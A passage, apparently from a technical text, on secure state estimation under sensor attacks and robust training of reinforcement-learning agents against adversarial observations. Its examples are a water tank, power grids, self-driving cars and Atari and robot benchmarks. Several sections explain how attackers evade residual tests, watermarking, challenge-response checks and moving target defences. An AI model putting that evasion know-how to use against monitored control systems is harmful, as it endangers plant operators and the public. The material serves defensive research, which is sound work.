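The level could have started at 100 with a false gauge B, or at 150 with a false gauge A. The flow meter's readings are consistent with both. This agrees with the theorem, since removing the two gauges leaves only the flow meter, which makes the system unobservable. If a third gauge replaced the flow meter, removing any two sensors would still leave a level gauge, and the controller could recover both variables despite one false sensor.

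A careless attacker can still reveal the true state. If gauge B stays at 150, it implies a change of 0 per step, while gauge A and the flow meter both imply 1. If only one sensor is false, it must be gauge B. The theorem's guarantee covers every attack, including the careful one that keeps a constant error of 50 centimetres.

No system can tolerate false readings from half its sensors or more. Fawzi and colleagues also show that "almost all" systems can tolerate any smaller number, as the thermometers do, in the sense that a system with random numbers in $A$ and $C$ would almost certainly do so. Three sensors should therefore tolerate one false reading, but the tank with two gauges and a flow meter tolerates none. Engineered plants can easily be exceptions because many of their sensors don't respond at all to some of the variables.

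The theorem's exact result holds only without noise. If the flow meter responded very slightly to the level, the system would count as observable, but if 50 extra centimetres of water raised the reading by 0.05, an ordinary error of 0.1 would hide the difference. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) treats noisy systems, and *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the definition to nonlinear ones. The theorem also assumes that the attacker keeps to the same set of sensors and that the defender knows an upper limit for $s$.

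For a state with $n$ variables, Fawzi and colleagues show that readings after the first $n$ steps never increase the number of false sensors a controller can correct. Letting the controller act on the raw readings, without first estimating the state, doesn't raise this limit either. They show that stabilising a linear plant and estimating its state are in some sense equivalent problems under sensor attacks. If some controller can stabilise the plant despite the attack, the state can also be worked out from the readings. Their controller may use all past readings, so a neural network with a memory would face the same limit.

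### The cost of the search

To find the state, a controller can look for the smallest set of false sensors that explains the data. There are 15,504 possible sets if five of 20 sensors are false, and about ten billion if ten of 50 are. Working out in advance how many false sensors a system can tolerate may take up to $2^p$ checks for $p$ sensors, or about a million for 20.

*On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) proves that recovering the state is NP-hard in general, so no fast method is likely to work for every system. Even checking whether a system stays observable after every removal of sensors is hard in a similar sense. But the time stays manageable if at least $2s + 1$ sensors can observe each of the plant's *eigenvalues*, numbers that describe its basic patterns of change. A designer can therefore keep the computation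 fast by choosing suitable sensors. The tank with three level gauges meets this condition for one false sensor.

Fawzi and colleagues also use an approximation that is quick to compute, which chooses the state that minimises the total size of the errors in the readings rather than the number of sensors with errors. If three thermometers read 20, 20 and 80, the total is 60 at a temperature of 20 and 120 at 80, so the method chooses 20. When all sensors measure a single quantity on the same scale, the chosen value is the median of the readings.

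The approximation fails if a few sensors dominate the total error. Suppose one of three thermometers shows five times the temperature, so it should read 100 when the temperature is 20. An attacker makes it read 400, while the other two correctly read 20. The total error is 300 at a temperature of 20 but only 120 at 80, so the method returns 80. Counting the sensors that disagree would still give 20. Rescaling the reading fixes this example, but in a system with several unknowns, different sensors may dominate for different errors.

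### When one cause corrupts several sensors

All of these results depend on an assumed value of $s$. Suppose the tank has five gauges and an attacker gains control of each independently with a probability of 1%. The chance that the attacker controls at least three, enough to defeat the majority, is about one in 100,000. But if there is also a 0.1% chance that an attacker corrupts the software update that all the gauges receive, the chance of failure is at least one in 1,000, even with ten more gauges from the same supplier.

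A shared network creates the same problem, as on the water testbed, where an intruder could have changed many sensors' readings from one place. Sensors that share a physical principle can also fail together. For example, several satellite receivers near a relay would all compute the same false position. Marzullo assumes that sensors fail independently, and suggests making this more likely by measuring the quantity of interest indirectly with some of them. A controller can compare a thermometer's reading with a temperature calculated from the gas's pressure, which an attacker doesn't change by heating the thermometer's tip.

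A single object may still deceive sensors that work on different physical principles. Many self-driving cars combine cameras with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, note that this combination protects a car only if an attacker can't deceive all the sensors at once. They therefore designed physical objects that can go undetected by both cameras and LiDAR.

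An attack like FGSM needs gradients, but camera and laser measurements of a solid object don't come with a formula for computing them. Some LiDAR systems also group the measured points into cells and compute summary features, which also blocks the gradients. Cao and colleagues developed a method that handles both problems, then 3D-printed the resulting objects and recorded them with real cameras and LiDAR devices. They report that the attack also worked with the victim's car in different positions and transferred between methods of combining the sensors.

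The attacker here controls neither device. Both measure a real object, and the error arises when software interprets the measurements. An engineer who counted compromised devices would set $s = 0$, although both channels wrongly indicate a clear road. In the theorem, however, $p = s = 2$, so the controller may not notice a conflict.

A radar that detected the object would contradict the other two channels, but the car would still treat the road as clear if it followed the majority vote. Braking whenever any channel reported an obstacle would avoid the collision, but the car would also brake for every false detection. An attacker could then stop it at will by deceiving just one channel.

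### A secret signal in the commands

A controller can test its existing sensors by making small random changes to its commands and checking that the readings respond. Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli studied this method, called *physical watermarking*, in a 2015 article. It is meant to detect attackers who replace current readings with a recording of normal operation.

In the tank, suppose a variable-speed pump supplies one litre per second, which matches average demand. At each ten-second step, the controller tosses a secret coin and adds or subtracts 0.2 litres per second. This changes the level by $\xi_t = \pm 0.2$ centimetres. Let $r_t$ be the reported change minus the change that the controller would expect without the secret signal. The detector calculates

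$$m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \xi_t\, r_t.$$

If the gauge works, $r_t$ contains $\xi_t$, so $m$ is about $0.2^2 = 0.04$. A recording contains the effects of old coin tosses, which are unrelated to the current ones, so $m$ is about 0.

Random demand makes the two cases harder to separate. If its effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 centimetres per step, the detector needs about 100 steps, or 17 minutes. If it raises an alarm whenever $m$ is below 0.02, it then has a false alarm rate of about 2% and misses 3% of replays. By then, a pump running at two litres per second could already have raised the water from 1.2 metres to the upper limit, which takes less than seven minutes. Doubling the secret signal gives a similar miss rate after 36 steps, or six minutes. The signal moves the pump away from its best setting at every step, which makes the water level less steady and perhaps increases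 wear.

The test also catches some attackers who don't use recordings. An attacker who reverses every random change in the water level without knowing the coin tosses also reverses the watermark, and $m$ becomes about −0.04. But an attacker who reads the commands can pass the test by keeping the watermark intact and reversing only the effects of demand. The perfect illusions in the earlier experiments would also pass, because the attacker's simulator used the agent's real actions.

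The test also fails to detect an error that the attacker adds to the real readings. If the false level falls a further 0.1 centimetres behind the true one at every step, each reported change still contains the full response to the coin toss. The watermark can therefore confirm that the readings respond to the pump even when the reported level is wrong.

A learned policy that chooses its actions at random could provide a watermark without extra disturbance. This would work only if the detector received each action and the attacker did not know it.

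### A challenge to the sensor

Shoukry and Tabuada mention earlier work on attacking the speed measurements of anti-lock brakes, which could make drivers lose control. PyCRA, which Shoukry and colleagues presented in 2015, tests sensors that emit a signal and measure what comes back. It switches off the sensor's signal at random moments. If the receiver still picks up a signal then, it must come from somewhere else.

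An ultrasonic level gauge on the rim of the tank measures the distance to the water by sending a pulse of sound and timing the echo. If an attacker plays a false echo for each expected pulse, the gauge could detect this by skipping pulses at random and checking whether an echo still arrives. Skipping one pulse in ten loses a tenth of the measurements, but the attacker's chance of escaping detection falls from 90% for a single expected pulse to 1% over 44.

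An attacker who waits to detect the pulse before replying can defeat this test. The water is 0.8 metres below the gauge, so the true echo arrives after about 4.7 milliseconds, which is plenty of time for an electronic device to detect the pulse and reply. A test that switches off a continuous signal is harder to beat, because the attacker's signal continues briefly after the switch-off. This test works only if the receiver can measure a delay as short as the attacker's reaction time.

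The method can't test a camera or an ordinary thermometer, because they emit no signal. It also doesn't expose an object that really reflects the sensor's signal, such as a board floating above the water or the 3D-printed objects on the road. Software that changes the reading after the test can also defeat it.

### Changing the grid that the attacker has studied

The coordinated attack on a power grid works only if the attacker knows $H$, the matrix that links the meter readings to the grid's state. A *moving target defence* changes the system so that this knowledge goes out of date. Grid operators can do this with devices that adjust the reactance of power lines, which affects how much power flows through each line.

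The three meters in the earlier example measure $x_1 = 20$, $x_2 = 30$ and their sum. To raise the estimate of $x_2$ by 5, the attacker adds 5 to the second and third readings. Before the attack, however, the operator changes the grid so that the third meter measures $x_1 + 1.2x_2$. The readings under attack are 20, 35 and 61, but a third reading consistent with the first two would be 62. The length of the residual is therefore about 0.5 instead of 0, which is still below the alarm threshold of 2.

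If the operator raises the coefficient to 2 instead of 1.2, the residual is just over 2 and sets off the alarm. But an attacker who raises only the estimate of $x_1$ still goes undetected, because the change doesn't affect how the readings depend on $x_1$. Small changes may therefore fail to expose an attack, and the operator has to choose carefully which lines to adjust.

In *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) tested this on simulated grids, using attacks designed to evade both the residual test and a neural-network detector. To defend the grid, they changed the line settings, replaced the single detector with a majority vote of ten different networks, or did both. The table gives results for a grid with 14 buses. The size of the change is an angle that measures how much the new $H$ differs from the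 old one, and the cost is how much more it costs to run the grid at its best permitted settings.

| Defence | Size of change to the grid | Attacks detected | Increase in operating cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten networks only | 0 | 94.2% | 0 |
| Small change only | 0.15 | 9% | Not given |
| Large change only | 0.4 | over 99% | 1.6% |
| Small change and ten networks | 0.15 | over 99% | 0.1% |

The combination has the same detection rate as a large change, at about a sixteenth of the operating cost. Training its networks took 26 minutes on this grid, but the operator can train them before the next change.

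The attacker in these tests knew the old grid settings and the original detector, but not the new settings. Chen and colleagues tested conventional defences, such as adversarial training, against an attacker who always knew the latest settings, and these defences caught none of the attacks. The comparison therefore mainly shows the value of keeping the new settings secret. An attacker who learns them before the next change would defeat the method. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that changing the settings every few hours is enough.

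### Learned policies as defenders

*ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to run a different moving target defence, which shuffles the labels that tell the control centre which sensor sent which reading and leaves the power lines unchanged. If an attacker changes what appears to be sensor 3's reading, the change may end up on sensor 8, where it probably won't fit the rest of the data. The control centre restores the order either with a secret number (the seed) or by predicting each sensor's reading and finding the best match. A deep Q-network selects how many sensors to shuffle, which ones, and how to restore each.

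The researchers call an attack stealthy if it reaches its intended sensor and escapes detection. On a 14-bus grid, 31% of attacks were stealthy without shuffling. Using the seed to shuffle a fixed 20% of the sensors reduced this to 13%, and shuffling all of them reduced it to 1%. But if the attacker had stolen the seed, 46% of attacks were stealthy when 20% of the sensors were shuffled, which is worse than no defence. Restoring the order incorrectly had moved false readings back to the sensors the attacker wanted to falsify.

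Restoring the order by prediction needs no seed, but it took about 90 milliseconds, compared with less than two using the seed. The trained agent's reward penalizes delay but not reliance on the seed, and on this grid the agent used the seed to restore about 88% of the shuffled sensors. Theft of the seed would therefore expose most of them. Haider and colleagues leave a full test of the mixed method with a stolen seed to future work.

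With the trained agent, fewer than 3% of attacks were stealthy on grids with 14, 57 and 118 buses. This figure leaves out false readings that reach the wrong sensor but still escape detection. On the 14-bus grid, attacks went undetected on about 7% of the sensors they reached. How much the learning contributes is also unclear. In 50 test episodes on this grid, the agent always shuffled 75% of the sensors and 2.2% of attacks were stealthy, compared with 2.7% under a fixed mixed scheme that shuffled 80%.

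Haider and colleagues then trained an attacker that received the defender's latest settings. The share of stealthy attacks stayed below 3%, but the error in the restored readings on the 14-bus grid rose from 15% to 38%. Detecting an attack was again easier than recovering the true values. In a real-time test with one physical sensor and 18 virtual ones, the system detected 83% of attacks. After each shuffle, it took an average of 78 milliseconds to start using the new labels, or 2.6% of each three-second cycle.

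The learned policy in this study protects a state estimator, and the grid's conventional control software acts on the estimate. The theorems on recovering the state also concern estimators and conventional control, not trained agents. In principle, one could place such an estimator in front of a trained policy without retraining the policy, as long as the estimate has the same form as the policy's usual observation.

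That would not stop most of the attacks on Atari agents and simulated robots, because those attackers could change every number in the observation. If the attacker can alter all 11 numbers that a Hopper agent observes, then $s = p$, and no way of combining them guarantees that the agent will even detect the attack. The agent would need a measurement other than those 11, or a limit on how many of them the attacker can alter.

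## Does robust training protect an agent that is shown false observations?

Even when an attacker can alter every number in an observation, the designer can still change the policy so that false observations do less harm. *Robust training* aims for a policy whose return stays high when an attacker alters observations within a given limit. In simulation, it has greatly reduced the damage from small changes. It helps much less against large ones, and cannot help at all against some of them.

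### Why attacks during training often failed

The simplest approach is *adversarial training*, which means attacking the agent while it trains. Researchers first used it to protect image classifiers. In the 2020 paper that introduced the SA-MDP, Zhang and colleagues tried it on simulated robots and found that it often made the agents worse. An ordinary PPO agent for Hopper scored 3,168 without an attack and 733 under the strongest of five attacks. An agent attacked on half of its training steps scored 174 and 42, and one attacked on every training step scored 6 and 4.

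The result was similar in video games. A DQN agent that trained on Pong with half of its frames under attack scored 10 without an attack, while an ordinary agent scored 21. Under attack, both agents scored −21, the minimum.

One reason is that training often used the wrong attacks. For PPO, the attacker looked for a false state $\hat{s}$ with a low estimated value, which doesn't necessarily cause a harmful action. Suppose the water tank's level is 1.5 metres. This attacker would report 1.6 metres, because a tank at its upper limit is in a bad state. The policy would then stop the pump, which is also the right action at 1.5 metres. An agent could train against thousands of such attacks without ever seeing the harmful one, a reading that is too low.

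Another likely reason is that agents collect their own training data. If attacks make a robot fall over at every attempt, it rarely receives the reward for walking and has little to learn from.

The outcome also depends on how researchers set up the training. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues tested a similar method on Hopper. The agent still scored 2,755 without an attack, but it scored 291 under the strongest attack, less than half of an ordinary agent's 636.

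### How much can an attacker cost the agent?

A false observation does harm only by changing what the agent does. Zhang and colleagues used this to derive a limit on the loss. They measure the change in behaviour by the *total variation distance* between two action distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions assign to the same set of actions. If an attack changes a Pong policy's probability of "up" from 73% to 40%, the distance is 0.33.

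Let $\delta$ be the largest distance that the attacker can cause in any state, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest reward or penalty for one step. We can derive the limit by imagining two copies of the agent that start in the same state, one under attack and one not:

1. At each step where both copies are in the same state, we can match their random choices so that they take the same action with a probability of at least $1-\delta$.
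2. As long as they do, they reach the same states and earn the same rewards. The chance that they have parted by step $t$, counting from zero, is at most $(t+1)\delta$.
3. Once they have parted, their rewards differ by at most $2R_{\max}$ per step.

Adding up the discounted differences gives

$$V_\pi(s) - \tilde{V}(s) \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (t+1)\,\delta \cdot 2R_{\max} \;=\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\delta,$$

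where $V_\pi(s)$ is the value without an attack and $\tilde{V}(s)$ the value under the strongest one.

The 2020 paper has a slightly smaller factor, $2[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]R_{\max}$. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) correct this to the factor above in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. The correction hardly matters in practice. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the factor rises from 19,802 to 20,000.

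For the coin-flipping policy in the three-state example, $\delta$ is zero, so the attacker can't reduce its value. For most policies, however, the limit is too loose to serve as a guarantee. If every reward lies between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no attack can reduce a policy's value by more than 200, but the formula gives a limit above 200 whenever $\delta$ is above 1%. The formula is still useful to a designer because it identifies $\delta$ as a quantity that training can reduce.

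### A penalty for changing behaviour

Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training objective. For each state that the agent visits, the penalty measures how much the worst false observation in $B(s)$ would change the agent's action. They adapted it to three learning algorithms:

- A PPO agent for a robot draws its action from a bell curve with mean $\mu(s)$ and a spread $\Sigma$ that doesn't depend on the state. By Pinsker's inequality, a small KL divergence between two such curves guarantees a small total variation distance, so the penalty uses the KL divergence:

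$$\frac12 \sum_s \max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s)\big).$$

- DDPG is an algorithm for continuous actions that always chooses the same action for the same observation. The total variation distance between two different fixed actions is 1, however similar they are. The researchers therefore imagine a little random noise on each action. The distance is then roughly proportional to $\|\pi(s)-\pi(\hat{s})\|$, and the penalty uses that length.
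- A DQN agent takes the action with the highest estimated return $Q$. If $a^*$ is its choice for the true state, the penalty for that state is

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\,\max_{a\neq a^*}\, \big[Q(\hat{s},a) - Q(\hat{s},a^*)\big],\; -c\Big\}.$$

The DQN penalty reaches its minimum when $a^*$ leads every other action by at least a small margin $c$ for every permitted observation. Suppose the agent prefers "up" in Pong, but for one permitted frame the network estimates 0.8 for "up" and 0.9 for "down". The penalty is then at least 0.1, and training adjusts the network to restore the lead of "up".

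Computing the penalty for PPO requires finding the $\hat{s}$ in $B(s)$ that changes the agent's behaviour most. The gradient at the true state gives no direction to search in, because the change in behaviour is at its minimum there and the gradient is zero. One method therefore takes several gradient steps with random noise added. Another, *convex relaxation*, calculates an upper limit on how far the network's output can move anywhere within $B(s)$. This limit is certain to cover the worst case, and training reduces it.

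Agents trained with the penalty lost much less of their score under attack. On Humanoid, a simulated robot whose observations contain 376 numbers, an ordinary PPO agent's score fell from 5,271 to 884 under the strongest of the five attacks, with a budget of 0.075. With the penalty, the score fell only from 6,624 to 6,074. The researchers trained each kind of agent at least 15 times, and most of the agents with the penalty withstood the attacks better. The agent with the penalty also scored higher without an attack, which suggests that learning to behave similarly in similar states can help ordinary training too.

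Results for DDPG were more mixed. On Ant, with a budget of 0.2, the penalty raised the score under attack from 142 to 2,007. On Walker it raised the score from 790 to 1,986, but the agent had scored 4,540 without an attack.

The Atari agents faced changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, about one brightness step of an ordinary image. Under an attack with ten gradient steps, the ordinary agent's score in Bank Heist fell from 1,308 to 56. An agent trained with the penalty scored 1,235 without the attack and 1,232 under it. The attack tried to change each action separately, so these scores don't show how the agents would do against an attacker who plans ahead.

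### Training against an attacker that learns

A penalty on changes in behaviour makes a fragile neural network more stable, but a policy can be vulnerable even without a neural network. The agent that fell into traps when its reported position was off by one cell had an exactly computed policy. To deal with this weakness as well, the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues introduces ATLA, short for alternating training with learned adversaries. It repeats two stages:

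1. Keep the attacker's network fixed. The agent acts on false observations, and the learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more reward.
2. Keep the agent's network fixed. The attacker, an SA-RL attacker that learns to plan ahead, adjusts its own network to reduce the agent's reward.

The agent therefore keeps facing attacks on its latest weaknesses. It has to learn from the false states it observed. The policy performed worse when the researchers trained it on the true states instead.

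They also gave some agents an LSTM, a neural network with memory, because earlier observations can help expose a false one. The next table shows how much each technique added to the score on Ant, with a budget of 0.15. The last column gives the score under the strongest of six types of attack, which together included hundreds of separately trained attackers. For each method, the researchers trained 21 agents and reported the results of the one with median robustness.

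| Training method for Ant | No attack | Strongest of six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | −872 |
| Memory only | 5,696 | −513 |
| Penalty only | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| ATLA without memory | 4,894 | 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 5,612 | 716 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 |

Neither memory nor a learned attacker was enough on its own for Ant. On Hopper, by contrast, ATLA with memory scored 1,224 under the strongest attack, slightly more than the 1,076 scored with the penalty alone. A heavier penalty did not match ATLA, and the heaviest penalty reduced the agent's score when it was not attacked to 1,436, less than half the normal score.

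These scores fell when Sun and colleagues used the same budget to attack the same types of agent with PA-AD, which plans the change in behaviour before it searches for a false observation. The Ant agent with the penalty dropped from 2,511 to −1,296, and the best ATLA agent from 3,765 to 220.

Sun and colleagues then used PA-AD as the attacker in alternating training. Their Ant agent scored 2,986 under PA-AD and 3,694 under SA-RL. In all four robot tasks, their agent did better than the earlier ATLA agent under PA-AD but worse under SA-RL, the attack that the ATLA agent had trained against. Some of these differences were small and may have been due to chance. Still, a fair test of either agent needs kinds of attackers that it didn't face in training.

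### Estimating the worst case without training an attacker

Alternating training requires extra data because the attacker needs its own experience. Two other methods calculate the effects of an attack from data that the agent collects when it is not under attack.

RADIAL-RL, which Oikarinen and colleagues published in 2021, first calculates limits on how much a false observation can change the network's outputs. For a Pong frame, convex relaxation might show that no permitted change can move the probability of "up" outside the range from 40% to 85%. RADIAL-RL then calculates the training loss as if that probability were 40% if "up" did better than average in that situation, or 85% if it did worse. This trains the policy to do well even when good actions get their lowest possible probability and bad actions their highest. The method can be overcautious, because there may be no single false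 observation that causes all of these changes at once.

WocaR-RL, which Liang and colleagues published in 2022, estimates the worst-case return of each action by assuming that in every later state, the attacker triggers the most harmful action that the permitted observations allow. Training then favours actions whose worst-case return is high. For example, when the tank's level is 1.5 metres, running the pump for one more step does no damage by itself, but the worst-case estimate accounts for the water moving closer to the upper limit, where a single false reading can do harm.

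Andam and colleagues show how these methods are related. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average return without an attack, $\pi^{wc}$ the policy's behaviour under the strongest attack, and $A^\pi(s,a)$ the *advantage* of an action, which is how much more it earns than the policy's average choice in that state. They prove that

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{wc}) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^{wc}}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big] \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{TV}(\pi,\pi^{wc})\big].$$

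Both averages are over the states the agent visits without an attack. The first term, which RADIAL-RL reduces, measures the harm from the actions the attacker triggers in those states. The second term, which the penalty of Zhang and colleagues reduces, accounts for an agent under attack ending up in different states. A similar inequality combines that penalty with the WocaR-RL objective. This explains the earlier finding that adding the penalty to other methods made agents more robust.

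### Why the strongest attacker can spoil training

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* that training against the strongest attacker helped agents withstand attacks much better but greatly reduced their return when they were not attacked. Compared with ordinary PPO, the return without an attack was 32% lower on Hopper, 56% lower on Walker, 72% lower on HalfCheetah and 68% lower on Ant. On Ant, the worst return under six attacks rose from −3,107 to 1,648, but the return without an attack was only 1,709.

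Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the way these algorithms improve a policy in small steps and stop when no small change helps. Suppose one robust policy barely moves the robot and another makes it walk well, but the policies in between are easy to attack. Ordinary training can pass through these intermediate policies because they get more reward than the first one. Under the strongest attacker they get less, so training gets stuck at the first policy. In a small example with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies led to a poor solution.

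BARPO instead trains the agent against a less damaging attacker, which tries to change the agent's behaviour as much as possible, whether or not the change lowers the return. It also mixes in ordinary training. Even without that mixture, training against this weaker attacker raised the return without an attack by 75% to 156%, depending on the robot. It also improved the worst return under attack, by 4% on Hopper and by 209% on HalfCheetah.

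### Five training methods on four robots

Li and colleagues also compared BARPO with three earlier methods, using the same robots, budgets and attacks. They trained 17 agents per method and reported median performance. Each cell of the table gives the score without an attack, then the lowest score under six attacks and the attack that caused it. RS stands for Robust Sarsa.

| Training method | Hopper, budget 0.075 | Walker, budget 0.05 | HalfCheetah, budget 0.15 | Ant, budget 0.15 |
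|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,081 → 79 (SA-RL) | 4,662 → 336 (PA-AD) | 5,048 → −213 (SA-RL) | 5,381 → −3,107 (PA-AD) |
| Penalty by Zhang and colleagues | 3,518 → 1,286 (PA-AD) | 4,875 → 997 (PA-AD) | 4,780 → 1,443 (SA-RL) | 5,367 → 2,355 (PA-AD) |
| RADIAL | 3,254 → 993 (SA-RL) | 2,531 → 426 (SA-RL) | 4,739 → 1,327 (RS) | 4,358 → 2,364 (SA-RL) |
| WocaR, including a similar penalty | 3,629 → 1,171 (RS) | 4,226 → 1,064 (PA-AD) | 4,723 → 2,270 (SA-RL) | 4,069 → 1,830 (PA-AD) |
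| BARPO | 3,684 → 1,340 (RS) | 4,732 → 2,699 (PA-AD) | 4,837 → 3,181 (PA-AD) | 5,024 → 2,825 (PA-AD) |

Every robust method beat ordinary PPO under attack on all four robots. But even BARPO, the best of them, lost between 34% and 64% of its score. The most damaging attack varied with the method and the robot, so testing with only one type of attack would have made several of these agents look safer than they were.

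Whether robust training is worthwhile depends partly on how often attacks occur. On Ant, BARPO scores 357 points lower than ordinary PPO when there is no attack and 5,932 points higher when there is one, so its average score is higher if attacks occur in more than about 6% of episodes. For WocaR, the threshold is 21%. On Hopper, all four robust methods score higher than ordinary PPO even without an attack.

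### Setting a limit instead of a weight

Most of these methods need a number, $\lambda$, that sets how much robustness counts relative to ordinary reward. Researchers usually choose it by trial and error and keep it fixed during training. Andam and colleagues let the designer choose the largest acceptable loss instead:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)-J(\pi^{wc}) \le \Delta.$$

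The program raises $\lambda$ when the estimated loss exceeds $\Delta$ and lowers it when the estimated loss is below $\Delta$. The program can't calculate the worst-case loss, so it uses an upper limit like the one above. It also leaves out some terms and estimates others from the states that the agent visits. Setting $\Delta$ to 20% of the agent's return therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack will reduce the return by at most 20%.

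A stricter limit did not always give a more robust agent either. On HalfCheetah under the Robust Sarsa attack, the version based on RADIAL-RL scored 4,680 with a limit of 20% but 888 with a limit of 10%.

Andam and colleagues tested each method on each robot against 2,328 attackers with different settings. The attacks took about 1,382 hours of processor time per method and robot, while training an agent took two to three hours. On HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL without the penalty scored 5,666 when it wasn't attacked but −89 under the worst of three types of attack. With the penalty, it scored 4,786 and 4,397. The best constrained agent scored 4,983 and 4,802, a loss of less than 4%.

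Agents were much harder to protect in Hopper. The best one scored 1,487 under attack and 2,617 without an attack, while an agent trained only with the penalty scored 3,555 without an attack.

These scores aren't comparable with those in the table by Li and colleagues. Andam and colleagues trained agents with many different settings and reported the one that did best under attack, whereas Li and colleagues reported a median. Someone who trains a single agent should expect a result closer to the median. But a designer who has the resources to run the tests may be able to train many agents and use only the best.

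### Attacks that leave the right action unchanged

In theory, an agent doesn't always have to choose between ordinary performance and robustness. Li and colleagues build on their 2024 and 2025 work, which modified the SA-MDP so that the attacker may only show states that require the same action as the true state. They call this an *intrinsic* SA-MDP. In the water tank example, the attacker could not report 0.8 metres when the level is 1.6, because the pump must run at one level and stop at the other.

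Under this restriction, the best policy without an attack is also the best policy under attack, because the right action for any observation the attacker may show is also right for the true state. The three-state example, in which no policy was best in every state, violates the restriction because its attacker may show any state at any time.

Real agents still fail under such limited attacks because training only approximates the best policy. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) addresses this problem in deep Q-networks. A Q-network should satisfy a Bellman equation in every state, and ordinary training reduces the average error in this equation. But the average can be small even when the error in one state is large. If the error is 10 in one state and zero in 9,999 others, the average is only 0.001, and an attacker can look for that one state.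 The paper's method, CAR-DQN, instead aims to reduce the largest error in any state, called the *infinity-error*.

Li and colleagues argue that the restriction holds in most practical tasks. This seems reasonable for changes of one brightness step in a video game, where the ball stays in the same place and the same move remains correct. It is much less plausible when an attacker can replace the whole screen or shift a gauge's reading by half a metre. The theory therefore supports the hope that better training can defeat small changes, but it does not cover false observations that turn a correct response into a harmful one.

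### What happens when the lie is large

In their study of illusory attacks, Franzmeyer and colleagues tested two defences at a small and a large attack budget. Adversarial pretraining trains the agent against an attacker beforehand, and randomised smoothing adds random noise to the observations before the policy acts on them. At the small budget, smoothing improved the agents' performance under attack by 61% on average, and adversarial pretraining by 10%. At the large budget, the improvements fell to 15% and 8%.

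The water tank shows why a smoother policy may not help against a large error. Suppose training with a penalty produces a policy whose probability of running the pump falls evenly from 100% at 0.8 metres to zero at 1.6 metres. A reading that is eight centimetres too low raises this probability by ten percentage points. The same error could switch the original policy from never running the pump to always running it. The smoother policy works well with true readings, typically keeping the level within 4.5 centimetres of 1.2 metres.

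However, if every reading is 45 centimetres too low, the water settles around 1.65 metres, above the upper limit, as it would with the original policy. The penalty reduces the effect of a false reading on each action, but a lasting error shifts every action in the same direction.

A heavier penalty could make the policy ignore the reading altogether and run the pump at random half the time. False readings would then have no effect, but the policy also couldn't use true readings to control the level. The level would wander until it left the tank's limits, even without an attack.

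### When full and empty look the same

Suppose now that the attacker can make every reading 70 centimetres too low. The controller starts up and receives a level of 0.85 metres. The tank may be nearly empty, at 0.85 metres, or it may be nearly full, at 1.55 metres, with the attacker lowering the reading. Later readings don't help, because an attack would lower them all by the same amount. The table shows the true level after six steps (one minute).

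| What the controller does | True start 0.85 metres, no attack | True start 1.55 metres, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the pump | 0.91 metres | 1.61 metres, above the limit |
| Stops the pump | 0.79 metres, below the limit | 1.49 metres |
| Runs the pump at every other step | 0.85 metres | 1.55 metres |

If the policy can only run the pump or stop it for the whole minute, no training can make it right in both cases, because, as with the integrity checks, identical data lead to the same response. Training that makes the right choice more likely in one tank makes it less likely in the other by the same amount.

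Training can still help the agent choose sensibly between the two risks. If an overflow costs ten times as much as a tank that is too low, stopping the pump has the lower expected cost when the chance of an attack exceeds one in eleven. An agent could learn this from experience if attacks were as common in training as in use. If the rates differ, the learned choice may be wrong.

Running the pump every other step is better than either, because supply then matches demand and the water stays within its limits in both cases. The policy needs a clock or a memory to do this. If it chose at random at each step, the level would typically move five centimetres in about 25 steps, or four minutes.

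Not every task has a cautious action like this. In the three-state example, even the coin flip gives up half of what the agent could earn without an attacker. In the tank, alternating works only while demand stays at one litre per second. If demand varied enough to move the level randomly by half a centimetre per step, the water would typically drift five centimetres in about 100 steps, leaving someone about 17 minutes to measure the level another way.

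## What does a robustness certificate guarantee?

A *certificate* is a proven lower bound on an agent's performance under every attack within a stated budget, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Tests cover only the attacks that researchers have tried, and several robustly trained agents did much worse once someone devised a new one.

### One action or a whole episode

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines two kinds of certificate. An *action certificate* guarantees that no change to the observation smaller than a stated distance will change the agent's action. A *return certificate* gives a lower bound on the total reward of an episode in which the attacker may alter every observation.

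With a budget of eight centimetres, the action certificate for the water tank's policy holds at a reading of 1.3 metres, ten centimetres above the switching point, but fails at 1.22 metres.

If action certificates hold at every step, the attacker can't change the first action, so the next true state is the same as without an attack. The same reasoning applies to each later step, so the return is unchanged too. One failure removes this guarantee, because a different action can lead to states that nobody has checked. In Pong, one wrong move as the ball arrives loses the point, even if certificates cover every other action.

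Action certificates can also fail when the return is safe. The water in the undisturbed tank stays very close to 1.2 metres, so with a budget of eight centimetres the certificate fails at almost every step. But an attack that small can't push the water past its limits, so the return stays at 0. Conversely, a policy that always runs the pump overflows the tank, even though it has a perfect action certificate for any budget.

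### Choosing the action with the best worst case

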